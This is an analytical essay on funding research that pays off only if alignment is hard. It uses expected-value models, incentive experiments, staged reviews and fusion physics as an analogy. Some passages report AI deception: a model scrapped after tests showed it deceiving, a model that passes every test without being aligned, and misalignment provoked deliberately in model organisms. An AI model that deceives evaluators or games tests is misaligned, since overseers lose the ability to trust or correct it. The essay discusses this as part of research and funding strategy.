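# Funding and judging alignment research with a distant payoff: lessons from fusion, ARPA agencies and mathematics

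## Why research that matters only if alignment is hard is difficult to judge

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. In much alignment research, a team can change how it trains a model, test the model and soon see whether its behaviour improved. Other alignment work cannot be tested this way, because the researchers are preparing for systems that do not exist yet and for difficulties that may never arise. Funders of that work have to judge which projects are good long before the final result is known, if it ever is.

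### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay by the company that makes the Claude models, uses chess to illustrate the basic problem. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but the novice can hardly spot the grandmaster's, and people have the same difficulty when they check the work of an AI system that outclasses them.

In 2023 nobody knew how serious the alignment problem would be, and Anthropic divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as training on human feedback are already almost enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

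A hard world here means a possible future in which ordinary training and testing are not enough to align very capable AI, so people need a deeper solution. The term covers the harder part of Anthropic's intermediate range but excludes futures in which no solution exists.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what a model did and see that it misbehaved. Once people can't do that, developers lose the ground truth they need to tell whether a fix worked. Hubinger used a scale of difficulty by a colleague, Chris Olah, that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. Little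 evidence so far rules out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The company measures alignment by having one AI system try to provoke another into misconduct and a separate model grade the transcript. Its models improved markedly on this measure during 2025. Leike still called this alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet superhuman.

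Later events have not settled whether alignment is hard. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed deception, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Optimists can point out that the tests caught the fault, while pessimists can point out that ordinary training produced it. Specialists still disagree strongly. In an August 2026 debate, published by the forum user gustaf (2026) as *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

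### Hard-world agendas and the case for them

A research agenda is a set of connected projects with a shared goal and a shared idea of how to reach it. A hard-world agenda is one whose value comes mainly from its use in hard worlds. Three stand out:

- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant to support alignment.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, looks for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, in order to detect and correct misalignment.
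- Work on mathematical safety guarantees, which the British agency ARIA has funded, aims at proofs that an AI system will stay within stated limits.

*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of the field, lists the "worst case" as the target of the kind of work the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does. Paul Christiano, who heads ARC, called its agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. ARC has also presented its work as a hedge. It says that practitioners may well adapt before failures turn catastrophic, but that developing methods in advance would lower the risk.

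John Wentworth gave the general argument for such bets in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. If that loop works for AI, people will probably survive without exceptional research. AI therefore kills everyone mostly in worlds where the loop fails, so research meant to change the outcome should focus on those worlds. The loop can fail because a system hides its faults, capabilities jump suddenly, or the harm shows up too late. Wentworth's example of late harm is leaded petrol, since no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed what decades of exhaust did to people.

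The weak step is the assumption that developers will succeed without extra help in worlds where alignment is easier. Hubinger thinks they could still fail in a steam-engine world, though that would be embarrassing. Anthropic's 2023 essay said safety research is most valuable in intermediate scenarios, where it is most likely to change the outcome. The disagreement is about where additional work would make the most difference, and a funder needs some way to quantify that.

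### The value of a hard-world agenda

The expected value of funding such an agenda is a product of four factors:

value = P(alignment is hard) × increase in P(usable result in time, given hard) × P(the result is used) × value of success

Here P stands for probability, and the increase is the part that the funder's money buys.

No grant can change **the chance that alignment is hard**. Hubinger's early 2024 estimates of the chance of catastrophe give a rough idea of its size: 5–10% from pre-training alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20–25% from long training on tasks that reward gaining resources and influence. The chance of at least one of these would be 20–25% if they overlapped as much as possible, and 35–50% if they never occurred together. Hubinger has since cut the pre-training figure to 1–5%. The chance of catastrophe differs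 from the chance that alignment is hard, because people might solve a hard problem in time, but these estimates suggest that the latter is far from both zero and one.

**The increase in the chance of a usable result** is the factor that depends most on which project the funder picks. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, offered a rough method for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose that every doubling of total effort brings the same chance of a solution, and that the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y is p. A small extra sum x then buys an added chance of about

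p × x / (z × ln(y/z))

If a field has spent $100 million and has an even chance of success by the time it has spent a hundred times as much, another $10 million raises its chance of success by about 1.1 percentage points. If the field needs ten thousand times its past spending for the same even chance, the increase is still about 0.5 points. A hundredfold error about the work remaining only halves the estimate, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the ratio of required spending to past spending.

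Cotton-Barratt warned that the method fails when success is out of reach for now, as with sending people to other stars. That warning applies here because the factor is conditional on alignment being hard, and this condition may rule out the early, low-effort solutions that the method depends on.

An alignment result also has to arrive in time, before developers build a system that they can no longer correct. Arriving earlier than that adds little. In Cotton-Barratt's worked example, fusion power, every year gained was worth a year's benefit. The example assumed annual research spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success within a hundredfold increase in resources. Each extra dollar returned about $22 by bringing the solution forward. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence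 within a year if developers do not slow down. On that estimate, an alignment agenda that needs five years would come too late in at least a third of the futures without a slowdown.

Automated alignment research complicates the estimate further. Leike expects a model about as good as people at alignment research to work out how to align its more capable successors. If so, it might find the agenda's result without the grant, and the grant would buy a smaller increase. Hubinger also favours automating the research, but sees reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts: the automated researcher itself needs aligning, someone has to know what to ask it and how to judge its answers, and a race between developers might leave it too little time.

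**The chance that the result is used** depends on AI developers. A correct theorem does not help if applying it makes a model much slower or worse, or if the leading company does not trust it. An unfinished research agenda can still count as used if later researchers, human or AI, build on it.

**The value of success** is the difference in value between a future in which developers apply the result and one in which alignment fails. It is enormous and nobody can measure it, but it is roughly the same for every agenda that matters only if alignment is hard, so it doesn't affect a funder's comparison of those agendas. It does matter when a funder compares them with unrelated causes, such as malaria nets.

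If the chance of a hard world is 30%, the increase is one percentage point and the chance of use is 50%, the first three factors multiply to 0.15%. Given the stakes, a funder might reasonably pay for that, but the grant has a 99.85% chance of making no difference to the outcome.

### Why final outcomes teach a funder little

Imagine a reviewer who looks back, after very capable AI has arrived, and asks whether the money was well spent.

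| World | Result of the agenda | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nothing usable | AI is safe and the money looks wasted |
| Easy | A sound method | AI is safe and the method looks unnecessary |
| Hard | Nothing usable | A disaster, and perhaps no reviewer |
| Hard | A sound method, in use | AI is safe, much as in an easy world |

Three of the four rows end with safe AI. To distinguish the last row from the easy worlds, somebody would have to build an equally capable system without the method and watch what it did, which is the experiment that alignment research exists to avoid. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a small-scale substitute called "model organisms", toy settings in which researchers provoke misalignment on purpose to study it and see which remedies work. It is uncertain how far the lessons carry over to much stronger systems.

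The final outcome is weak evidence of whether a funder backed a good agenda. Suppose a good agenda has a 5% chance of a usable result in a hard world and a poor one has a 0.5% chance. With the 30% and 50% from above, the good agenda has a 0.75% chance of changing the final outcome for the better and the poor one has a 0.075% chance, so the good one is worth ten times as much. If a funder starts with even odds on which of the two it backed, and then learns for certain that its agenda did not change the outcome for the better, the probability that it backed the good one falls only from 50% to 49.8%.

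Waiting for warning signs may not help. Anthropic cautioned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that is good at passing tests could pass every one without being aligned.

Setbacks along the way are also ambiguous, because they may mean either that the approach is unsound or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who tries one approach after another without knowing which are sound or how hard the problem is. "Hard" in this model means that even a sound approach succeeds slowly. Suppose that half of all approaches are sound, and that a sound one succeeds about once a year on an easy problem and once in ten years on a hard one. After three years of work on one approach without success, the chance that it is sound has fallen from 50% to 5% if the researcher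 knows the problem is easy, but only to 43% if the researcher knows it is hard. If the researcher initially considered easy and hard equally likely, the chance is 28%.

Wu proves that when researchers don't know how hard a problem is, their best strategy alternates between new approaches and ones they dropped earlier. If they know the difficulty, returning to a dropped approach is never worthwhile. A funder who takes three years without results as proof that an agenda has failed is in effect assuming that the problem is easy, which is an odd assumption about an agenda that matters only if alignment is hard. Researchers in Wu's model also always recognize a breakthrough, but alignment researchers may not.

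A funder that hires experts to judge research must still work out which experts to trust. Wentworth observes that people who know little about software cannot tell good software engineers from bad ones, and that the same is true in most fields. Clients normally learn whom to trust from results. Research that matters only if alignment is hard produces few final results, so its funder can pick the wrong advisers and go on trusting them for years.

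### Distant, uncertain and conditional payoffs

Distance, uncertainty and conditionality cause separate problems, and many fields have only one or two of them. Distance delays the results. A fusion plant may be decades away, but when someone switches one on, everyone will see whether it produces electricity. Uncertainty means that most projects fail, so funders usually back many. A funder that backs fifty independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of at least one success and can learn from the projects that succeed.

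That remedy fails when every project depends on the same fact about the world, as research that matters only if alignment is hard does. If the same fifty projects can show their worth only in a world where alignment is hard, and that world has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one visible payoff falls to 28%. Adding projects can never raise it above 30%. If alignment is easy, all fifty look useless, including the brilliant ones. In either world, a funder can still judge the research itself by checking whether a proof is correct, whether an explanation predicts what a network does, and whether a question that blocked progress last year still blocks it.

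Other fields have had to pay for research on that kind of evidence. The US government has promised fusion companies milestone payments, fixed sums that they receive only after reviewers verify an agreed technical result on the way to a power plant. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the agencies modelled on it rely on programme managers. These are technical experts on fixed terms who design a funding programme, pick its projects and can change or end them. Patronage has long funded part of mathematics, with a university, institute or rich donor supporting a person or institution for years without agreeing on deliverables.

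## Choosing between milestones, managed programmes and open-ended support

A funder first has to decide what to promise researchers and what to ask in return. With milestone payments, it specifies only the results it wants. In a managed programme, it also steers the work, and with open-ended support it leaves both to the researchers. Three questions help narrow the choice.

### Three questions for the funder

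The funder should be able to state the goal as a result that an outsider would recognise, such as a battery that stores electricity at a given cost. A better understanding of agency is not specific enough.

The choice depends partly on whether anyone can observe progress towards the goal, which may be impossible even when the goal is clear. A mathematician can state a conjecture exactly and still be unable to say, after five years, whether the proof is half finished.

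The researcher often knows best what to try next, because they know why the last attempt failed. But a manager who follows ten teams may know that one has already solved the problem holding up another.

| Goal | Progress | Who knows the next step | Suitable support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Visible through tests agreed in advance | The research team | Milestone payments |
| Clear | Visible, but the right tests change as the work goes on | A manager who sees many projects | Managed programme |
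| Clear | Hidden until near the end | The research team | Long support for work on that goal |
| Unclear | Hard to see | The research team | Patronage |

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) sorts funders by who supplies the ideas and who controls the work. ARPA agencies (DARPA and its imitators) supply many of the ideas and control much of the work. Venture capitalists take ideas from founders but are closely involved in the business. The Gates Foundation chooses an area and lets researchers work freely within it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both the ideas and the control to its scientists, who have published more high-impact papers than similar scientists on grants with predefined aims.

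An alignment funder could therefore choose the problem and leave researchers to work on it unmanaged. But Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the parts of the ARPA model work best together. For example, a manager who is free to pick risky projects also needs the power to stop them. Nobody had tested this idea when they wrote.

### When the ARPA model fits

One of the three conditions Azoulay and colleagues set for using the ARPA model is that the mission has quantifiable goals and sub-goals, so that a manager can track progress. For example, ARPA-E, the US agency for energy research, once required battery projects to show a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and an engineer could check a proposal against that figure.

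The technology should also be young. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which effort brings slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again as the technology matures. The ARPA model suits the bottom of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have explored it.

Finally, something must block the path from idea to use. In the drug industry, large companies routinely buy promising treatments from start-ups, so the path is fairly open. A new energy technology often needs a lot of capital for demonstration plants and has to compete with established suppliers from its first day on the market.

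Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the ARPA model suits basic research, where sub-goals are hard to define. They have the same doubt about the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand a brain. Their view of where the model fits is informed judgement. All four took part in an official review of ARPA-E, but they concede that there is little evidence on how well the model works.

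Alignment research falls on both sides of this line. Work on current models easily meets the first condition. Anthropic already scores how often its models misbehave when provoked, so a funder could ask for a better score. But developers want well-behaved products and pay for much of this work themselves, so few obstacles keep the results from being used.

Among hard-world agendas, mathematical safety guarantees are the best fit for a managed programme. A manager can ask for a proof that covers a larger system than last year's or rests on weaker assumptions. The techniques are young, and their adoption is blocked because a developer who uses them must accept a slower or more limited system, while everyone shares the safety benefit. It is still hard to measure whether the mathematical description of harm matches what people would regard as harm.

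A funder can measure progress in the Alignment Research Center's search for formal explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, even though that goal sounds much like understanding the brain. The funder can check how accurately an explanation predicts a network's behaviour and how large a network it works for. The researchers probably know better than any manager which kind of explanation to try next, so milestones that leave the choice of method to them may suit this work better than close management.

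Agent foundations counts as basic research. Its researchers are still working out which questions to ask about goals and agency, and they have no technology yet to place on an S-curve. Patronage suits this work better. A milestone such as "define agency" would tempt researchers to deliver any definition just to meet it.

A funder can also reword a project's goal so that it meets the first condition. For example, "understand what models are thinking" could become "find the fault that another team has hidden in a model, in eight cases out of ten". Researchers might then reach the narrower goal without getting closer to the wider one, for instance because deliberately hidden faults are easier to find than natural ones.

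### Rewards that encourage exploration

The form of support also affects what researchers dare to try. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyses this with a mathematical model in which an employer hires a worker for two periods. In each period the worker can shirk, use a known method or try a new one, and either succeeds or fails.

Let p be the known method's chance of success, q the new method's chance on the first try, and r the new method's chance on the second try if the first succeeded. Manso assumes that q < p < r. The new method is therefore less likely to succeed than the known one at first, but more likely to succeed after one success.

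Trying it can still make sense. If it fails, the worker has lost one period and returns to the known method. If it succeeds, the second period benefits as well. Over the two periods together, the new method is worth trying if

q ≥ p / (1 + r − p)

If p is 50% and r is 70%, a first-try chance of about 42% is enough. A lower chance is enough when there are more periods, or when colleagues can copy a successful method.

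The employer in this model sees the worker's results but not which method the worker used. Ordinary performance pay rewards every success, so it pushes the worker towards the known method, which succeeds more often in the first period. Manso derived the cheapest contract that makes the worker try the new method instead. It pays nothing for early success alone and rewards success in the second period, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may even pay for early failure, because early failure is then better evidence that the worker tried the new method than two successes in a row would be.

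The employer also has to commit to both periods at the start. Under a series of one-period contracts, encouraging exploration is more expensive and sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking but also makes the known method more attractive.

For a research funder, this favours one five-year grant with a serious evaluation at the end over five one-year grants. The employer in Manso's model can always see whether the second period succeeded, but the funder of a hard-world agenda often can't, so it would have to reward something visible late in the grant, such as a proof that has survived checking.

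*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district, but admitted never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but only with a very different recipe, so participants who moved there risked losing money before they found it.

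Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to five pay schemes:

| Pay | Ended at the best location | Early choices away from the business district |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% | 51% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 80% | 82% |
| The same, but dismissal after period 10 if profits are low | 45% | 47% |
| The same, with compensation on dismissal | 65% | 59% |

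People whose pay depended only on late profits did best. They also earned the stand the highest average profit, 111 units of the experiment's currency per period, compared with 102 for people on a fixed wage and 96 for those who received a share of all profits. People on a fixed wage explored too, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records. This is a warning about patronage without later judgement, though mathematicians probably care more about their research than the paid volunteers cared about the lemonade stand.

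The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of late rewards. Ederer and Manso point out that this result depended on where they set the threshold for keeping the job, since people could expect to reach it by following the previous manager's advice, without exploring. A research milestone has the same flaw if a team can reach it with familiar methods. A milestone that only a new approach could reach would give researchers a reason to explore.

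The evidence for compensation is weaker than the table suggests. The last two figures for the best location leave out people who were dismissed. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone at the end of period 10, compensation no longer made a statistically significant difference to whether people found the best location, although the harm from the threat remained clear. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a replication with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, which the registry still listed as under way in March 2026.

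Tolerating failure has a drawback that neither the model nor the experiment covers. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, argue that it makes researchers bolder but prevents the funder from stopping a failing project. Some radical projects are worth starting only because the funder can stop them early, so an investor who promises to be patient with every project will turn those down and back safer ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf have profit-seeking investors in mind, and they accept that a government can fund something like the Moon landing for other reasons. But a charitable funder with a limited budget still has to consider how much the ability to stop a project is worth.

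### The value of a staged review

Suppose a project costs £10m, has a 10% chance of success and is worth £150m if it succeeds. Funding it outright has an expected benefit of £15m, or £5m after costs. The funder could instead spend £2m, hold a review, and release the other £8m only if the project passes.

The value of this arrangement depends on two kinds of error. Let s be the share of eventual successes that reviewers pass, where an eventual success is a project that would succeed with full funding. Let f be the share of eventual failures that they pass. The expected net gain in millions of pounds is

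14.2 × s − 7.2 × f − 2

The £14.2m is the expected net gain from a 10% chance of gaining £150m after spending a further £8m. The £7.2m is the expected loss from a 90% chance of wasting that £8m, and the £2m is the cost of the first stage.

| Review | Eventual successes passed | Eventual failures passed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | £5m |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | £12.2m |
| Fairly good | 80% | 30% | £7.2m |
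| No better than a coin toss | 50% | 50% | £1.5m |

The fairly good review adds £2.2m to the project's value. The coin toss saves £4m on average but loses £7.5m, half of the expected benefit. If reviewers pass 30% of failures, they must also pass about 65% of eventual successes for the review to be better than none. A poor milestone can therefore be worse than no milestone, even if the review itself costs nothing.

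A good review can also make an unattractive project worth starting. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes a $110 project with a 1% chance of paying $10,000, which loses $10 on average. An initial test that one such project in ten passes would raise the chance of success to 10% for those that pass. If the $110 is spent only after a pass, the project is worth starting as long as the test costs less than $89. The test in this example never rejects a project that would have succeeded, and few real tests are that good.

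The value of success also affects how accurate reviewers must be. If success were worth £1.5bn instead of £150m, reviewers who pass 30% of failures would have to recognise about 97% of eventual successes for review to be worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the funder keeps the money saved by stopping projects. A funder with a fixed budget and a queue of equally good projects can spend it on the next one, so the enormous value of success in alignment is not by itself a case against review.

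With £100m, such a funder can pay for ten of the original projects in full and expect one success. With the fairly good review, it can start about 21 projects and expect 1.7 successes. With the coin toss, it can start about 17 and expect only 0.8. To match the one success expected without a review, reviewers who pass 30% of failures now need to recognise only about 45% of eventual successes, however much a success is worth. Strict reviews therefore make more sense when a funder is short of money than when it is short of good projects.

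Reviewers also tend to misjudge the boldest work. Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) examined 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health and measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant produced extreme results, good or bad, and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. On every measure, the renewal rate was 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. Some penalty may be reasonable, and these data cannot prove that risk caused the difference. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced work that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict with risky grants.

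A funder may never discover such mistakes. Early drug trials are often too small to detect a real benefit. *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (2017) explains that a drug that wrongly fails an early trial is dropped, so no larger trial corrects the error. A research funder could estimate its error rate by continuing a few rejected projects, chosen at random. In the example above, each continued project would cost £8m, and under a hard-world agenda even completing it might not show whether the reviewers had been wrong.

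The calculation also assumes that researchers do the same work whether or not they expect a review. Manso's model and the lemonade experiment give reasons to doubt that. If teams choose safer approaches to pass the review, and this lowers the chance of real success from 10% to about 8%, the advantage of the fairly good review disappears.

Finally, a review needs a stable definition of failure. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option*, observe that exploration often changes the choices open to a company, and that the more it does, the harder it is to decide when to give up. A team looking for formal explanations of neural networks might learn in its second year that it had been using the wrong notion of explanation, and miss its milestone because of its most useful finding. A funder who expects such discoveries should let the team propose new milestones, or promise a fixed term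 and judge the work at the end.

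## Measuring distance from the goal: the example of fusion physics

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. Nobody has built a fusion power plant yet, but physicists have long been able to calculate how far an experiment falls short of what a plant needs. They use a progress measure, a quantity they can observe now that tracks the distance to the final goal.

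### The conditions for net energy

Most fusion projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at great speed, so the fuel has to be several times hotter than the centre of the sun. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy released and can stay in the plasma and heat it. The neutron escapes with the rest, which a power plant would turn into electricity.

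In 1955 John Lawson, at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated when fusion releases more energy than the heating consumes. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend the calculation to a plasma that leaks heat. It uses three quantities:

- The density n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre.
- Physicists give the temperature T in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million °C.
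- The energy confinement time τ is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. A long confinement time means good insulation, not a long experiment.

Each cubic metre of plasma releases fusion power of n² × r, where r depends only on temperature. Doubling the density quadruples this power, because there are twice as many nuclei and each has twice as many others to hit. The helium returns a fifth of the power to the plasma. Outside heaters supply the fusion power divided by Q, where Q is the gain, the ratio of fusion power to heating power. Leaks remove 3nT/τ, and radiation removes n² × b, where b also depends only on temperature. The plasma stays equally hot if heating and losses balance:

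n²r/5 + n²r/Q = 3nT/τ + n²b

Dividing by n² and rearranging gives

nτ = 3T / (r/5 + r/Q − b)

At a given temperature, density multiplied by confinement time (nτ) determines the gain. If this product is large enough, the helium alone keeps the plasma hot and operators can switch off the heaters. Physicists call this ignition, and the Lawson criterion is the combination of temperature and nτ needed for it.

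Engineers can trade density against time. ITER, a huge international experiment under construction in France, should hold its heat for 3.7 seconds. SPARC, a smaller machine that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, should hold its heat for only 0.77 seconds, but at four times the density. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a fuel capsule to more than a hundred billion times ITER's density, for less than a billionth of a second.

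Temperature cannot be traded off in the same way, because below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million °C, a plasma radiates more heat than its helium supplies and cannot ignite however good the insulation is. Physicists therefore often use the product of all three quantities, called the triple product, nTτ. It must reach at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s/m³ for a gain of 1 and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition, both at about 14 keV. These figures assume a pure and uniform plasma. A real plasma is hottest in the middle and contains impurities, so it needs a central value of roughly 10²¹ for a gain of 1.

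### From gain to electricity

Experimenters usually report scientific gain, which is the fusion power divided by all the heating power that enters the reaction vessel, including any that the fuel does not absorb. For a laser experiment, it is the fusion energy divided by the energy of the laser light.

A scientific gain of 1 is still well short of a power plant. Let h be the efficiency with which the machine turns electricity into heating, and e the efficiency with which it turns the resulting heat back into electricity. For every unit of electricity that the machine uses, the surplus is

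e × h × (Q + 1) − 1

Wurzel and Hsu treat 40% for e and 70% for h as typical of machines that confine plasma with magnets. At a scientific gain of 1, such a machine would recover 56% of the electricity it used. It would break even at a gain of about 2.6. A commercial plant also has to sell enough electricity to pay for itself, so Wurzel and Hsu estimate that magnetic machines need a gain of about 20. They estimate that laser machines need about 100, because even a good laser would waste some 90% of its electricity.

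### Progress before any payoff

Wurzel and Hsu collected published results from dozens of experiments and updated the collection in 2025. The table lists several tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold plasma in a magnetic field. The last column gives the ideal ignition value divided by each machine's result.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Factor short of ideal ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
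| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 |
| Alcator A, United States | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 |

In 26 years the best result rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. None of these machines produced net energy, and most experiments did not use tritium, so they released hardly any fusion energy. A funder could still see that the machines were getting closer to ignition, because density, temperature and confinement time can be measured in ordinary hydrogen or deuterium.

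Funders also used the same numbers to help choose between designs. In 1969 the Soviet T-3 tokamak reached about 200 times the triple product of Model C, an American machine with a different magnetic design, the stellarator. British physicists took their own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the Soviet temperature measurements. Princeton then converted Model C into a tokamak, which by 1971 had more than tripled T-3's result.

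A single number such as the triple product can also mislead. The clearest example in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) is MagLIF, an American experiment that compresses magnetised fuel. Its plasma, at only 2.6 keV, was too cold to ignite at any density, even though its triple product was above 10²¹, which looks like enough for a gain of 1. TFTR has the highest triple product of any tokamak partly because it ran at more than 40 keV, far above the most useful temperature. Its best gain was 0.28, while JET reached 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product.

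A funder should therefore ask for the temperature as well as the product. It should also check how a team measured confinement, since advocates of a design sometimes use the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time, which can inflate the result.

### The National Ignition Facility

NIF is the only machine that has released more fusion energy than was put into its fuel target. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush the capsule of fuel inside it. Achieving this result took two million joules of laser energy. When John Nuckolls proposed laser fusion at Livermore in the 1960s, he estimated that it would take about 1,000 joules, according to the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

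Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* reports that the $3.5 billion facility opened in 2009, seven years late and more than $2 billion over budget. Its main purpose was to support the US nuclear weapons programme. The laboratory aimed to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. In laser fusion, ignition usually means a gain above 1. Almost none of the necessary instruments were in place when the building was finished, and *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* notes that installing and testing equipment took about half of the three years available.

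The deadline passed without ignition. The campaign had come a hundred times closer to the goal but was still a factor of ten away, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012). Officials had based the schedule on inaccurate computer simulations of the implosion. Christopher Deeney, an official at the agency in charge, admitted that the campaign would have succeeded by then if the simulations had been accurate. The agency cut ignition experiments from about 80% of NIF's time to less than half.

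Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016) reported that the agency was asking whether NIF could ignite at all in its existing form. Stephen Bodner, who had run a rival laser programme for the US Navy, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent ignition, and he then considered himself vindicated. Contrary to his prediction, NIF achieved ignition on 5 December 2022.

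| Experiment | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.51 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.36 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The NIF team credits its progress to better capsules, more laser energy, better instruments and detailed three-dimensional simulations, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that it has since limited the laser to 1.9 MJ while it repairs worn optics. A planned upgrade to 2.6 MJ could bring yields above 30 MJ.

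A funder who watched only the gain would have seen almost no progress until 2021. Near ignition, helium heats the fuel, which speeds up fusion and produces more helium, so a small improvement in the implosion can multiply the output. The triple product was a better measure of progress in the early years, since it was already high when the gain was tiny. But it stopped being useful at ignition. NIF's August 2021 experiment released about 25 times as much energy as the one in August 2017, with a slightly lower triple product, because burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore track NIF by its gain from that experiment on.

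Even the record experiment was far from producing net electricity. With a laser as efficient as the one Wurzel and Hsu assume for a power plant, a gain of 4.13 would return only about a fifth of the electricity used. NIF's actual laser is much less efficient.

### ITER and SPARC

ITER's designers want a plasma that releases ten times as much power as its heaters supply. When the partner governments signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. A schedule adopted in 2010 moved that to 2019, with deuterium-tritium experiments from 2027. A 2016 revision moved these dates to 2025 and 2035. The current baseline, from 2024, schedules research to start in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039.

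The start dates are not quite comparable, because the first plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the machine due in 2034 should be ready for research. But deuterium-tritium experiments are now planned for twelve years later than in the 2010 schedule. Much of the delay came from manufacturing and installing parts, some of which were defective and needed repair. Nobody could have predicted these problems from plasma measurements.

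Costs have risen too. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power*, 2026). Assembly has recently gone better. Workers installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine sections almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). They added the seventh in late November 2026, and *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the other two.

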